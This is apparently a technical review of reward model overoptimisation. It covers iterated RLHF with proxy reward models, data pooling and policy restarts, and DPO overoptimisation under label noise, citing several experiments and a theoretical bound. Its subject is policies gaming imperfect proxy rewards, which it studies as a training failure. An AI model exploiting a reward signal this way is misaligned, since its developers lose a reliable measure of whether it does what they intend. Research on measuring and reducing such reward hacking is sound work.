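Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the multi-round experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million weights, fine-tuned on example answers, and they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion weights in place of the raters. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model with 70 million weights, always from the same checkpoint,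 and ran PPO against it for 6,000 steps with a penalty strength of 0.0001. They scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps.

They ran four rounds with eight random seeds for nearly every set-up, and varied three choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; all rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds, of constant size |
| Reward | Latest reward model; mean score of all models so far; lowest score of any model so far; one model with averaged weights |
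| Starting policy | SFT model; latest policy; a point between the last round's starting and final weights |

To compare the ways of handling data, every round started again from the SFT model and used only the latest reward model. In round one, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By round four, it stayed positive even at high divergences, whichever data the reward model had learned from. Pooling the data worked best, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200. Sampling did slightly better than using only the latest data, and it made little difference whether the sample included every prompt exactly once.

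Fresh data must have helped even without an increase in quantity, because the latest-only proxy was trained on the same number of comparisons in round four as in round one. Pooling also increases the amount of data, to 4,000 comparisons by the end. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training for one pass on four times as much data improved the gold score, but making four passes over the original data didn't. A single round with 4,000 comparisons might therefore give part of pooling's advantage, but Wolf and colleagues didn't test this.

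Combining reward models was less effective than pooling data. With the small proxies, averaging their scores or their weights did about as well as using the latest proxy alone. With proxies of 160 million weights, the methods that used the mean or the lowest score improved the most, and by round four they came close to the result from pooled data.

### Early errors that later rounds don't repair

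Whether overoptimisation in one round affected later rounds depended on the starting policy. Runs that continued from the latest policy overoptimised again in round two, and their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Runs that used the same sampled data but restarted from the SFT model improved in every round. Runs that started from interpolated weights improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

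Wolf and colleagues attribute the carry-over to falling entropy. After long training, the policy gives nearly all its probability to a few responses, so new samples hardly differ from each other. This agrees with a bound that Razin and colleagues proved on the policy gradient, which implies that learning slows when the policy's responses all get similar rewards. A new reward model may correctly give the policy's bad behaviour a low score, but training can't reinforce an alternative that the policy never produces.

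In the interpolated runs, the reference policy changed along with the starting weights, so either could be the cause. The starting weights are more likely, because with a penalty strength of 0.0001, even a KL divergence of 200 subtracts only 0.02 from the reward.

Restarting the policy does not completely erase an early mistake, because the overoptimised policy has already generated responses for the next dataset. This can be useful when data is pooled across rounds, since the gold model labels the responses that the old proxy misjudged, and the next policy starts without the overoptimised behaviour.

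### A plateau in score

For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every set-up. These results contradict the prediction of equal gains from each round, but they aren't a clean test of the formula. The best runs restarted every round, so their distances didn't accumulate across rounds, and any improvement had to come from better reward models. The runs that continued from the latest policy went well past their peaks.

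Wolf and colleagues measured each policy's gold score and its distance from the SFT model. Policies can match on both measures and still give different answers, so the results also don't show that the runs approached a common policy. The paper also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both. In every round, the two distributions again became less alike at high KL divergences, a mismatch that average scores can hide.

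Shrinking gains are likely even if nothing is converging, because each new batch is a smaller share of the pooled data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that *M* comparisons can support. If *K* is the largest KL divergence allowed, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

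where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and *p* is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. The proof assumes that rewards follow a normal distribution. With *p* = 1, going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons raises the part of the limit that depends on data by 4.5%. The next 1,000 add 2.4%, and the 1,000 after that 1.6%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this pattern with a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted growth with the square root of log *M* fitted well, with an R² of 97% to 99%. But their proof holds only if researchers choose the comparisons without knowing the rewards. In repeated rounds, earlier feedback shapes the policy that writes the new responses, so several rounds could do better than the formula allows.

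The failed recoveries are the stronger evidence that runs can reach different end points. Seeds with the same gold model and procedure ended up with different scores because of what happened in an early round. This shows that a difference can outlast the reward model that caused it, though it isn't path dependence in the strict sense, since every policy generates its own comparisons and the data differ too. All the runs used PPO, so they can't show how large a difference two optimisers would create. But if one optimiser passed the peak within 6,000 steps and another didn't, a team that continued from the latest weights could carry that difference into every later round.

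Wolf and colleagues also consider whether performative prediction theory, with the reward model treated as the deployed model, could guarantee a single end point. The convergence theorem requires limited sensitivity to changes in the reward model. This condition generally fails with PPO, because a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different policy. Even a stable proxy reward model might contain errors, since one with 70 million weights may be unable to match a gold reward model a hundred times its size.

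### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO overoptimises too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss stops pushing a pair apart once its margin is large enough, each with seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs of the largest model (6.9 billion weights) did best within the first quarter of a single epoch. IPO overoptimised less, and showed little or no overoptimisation with the largest model.

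So the best stopping point can come long before training reaches the large margins that separable data allow. Training statistics don't show where it is either, since Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between a DPO model's win rate and either its loss or its pair-ranking accuracy. The 2022 formula fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in *d* fitted them about equally well.

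One explanation for the overfitting is that the feedback doesn't constrain responses that nobody has compared. Suppose one labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and the reference policy gives both the same probability. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy can reach that minimum by giving each of them 50%, or by giving each 1% and an unseen response C the other 98%. The labellers' disagreement keeps the difference in log-probability between A and B finite, but it doesn't limit the probability of C.

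*TPMM-DPO* studied three rounds of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B. After each round, a reward model with 13 billion parameters labelled new responses, and the researchers reversed some of the labels at random. The usual practice is to use the latest policy as the reference for the next round. The researchers compared this with using a merged reference, whose parameters are a weighted average of those of all models so far. The table gives win rates against the SFT model.

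| Labels reversed | Reference policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Latest | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 0% | Merged | 58.2 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | Latest | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 10% | Merged | 56.8 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 50% | Latest | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | Latest | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

The paper attributes the late decline to errors that build up from round to round. With 10% of labels reversed, the win rate fell 1.8 points in round three, which could be chance because the standard error on 1,000 test prompts is about 1.6 points. On prompts from a different dataset, the win rate fell from 57.4 to 51.1, which is harder to attribute to chance. But when half the labels were wrong, and so carried no information, three rounds barely changed the model. The decline with 70% of labels reversed isn't good evidence of accumulation either, because most labels then favoured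 the worse response and the model may have learned that preference.

Merging raised the final win rate by 8.7 points when 10% of labels were reversed and by 6.9 points when none were, so most of its benefit can't come from removing label noise. Merging in older models keeps the reference policy from moving as far, much as partial refreshing does, and that may be enough to explain the gain.

Ensembles might also make separate runs more alike. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several DPO policies on separate parts of the data and combine them in a way that favours responses on which they agree. This should make a response less likely if its probability depends on which comparisons a policy happened to see, but it wouldn't remove an error that all the policies share. The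 paper proves that, for tabular policies, the method needs good coverage of only one policy, unlike DPO. This guarantee concerns the quality of the combined policy, so it doesn't establish that two teams using the method would get the same policy.
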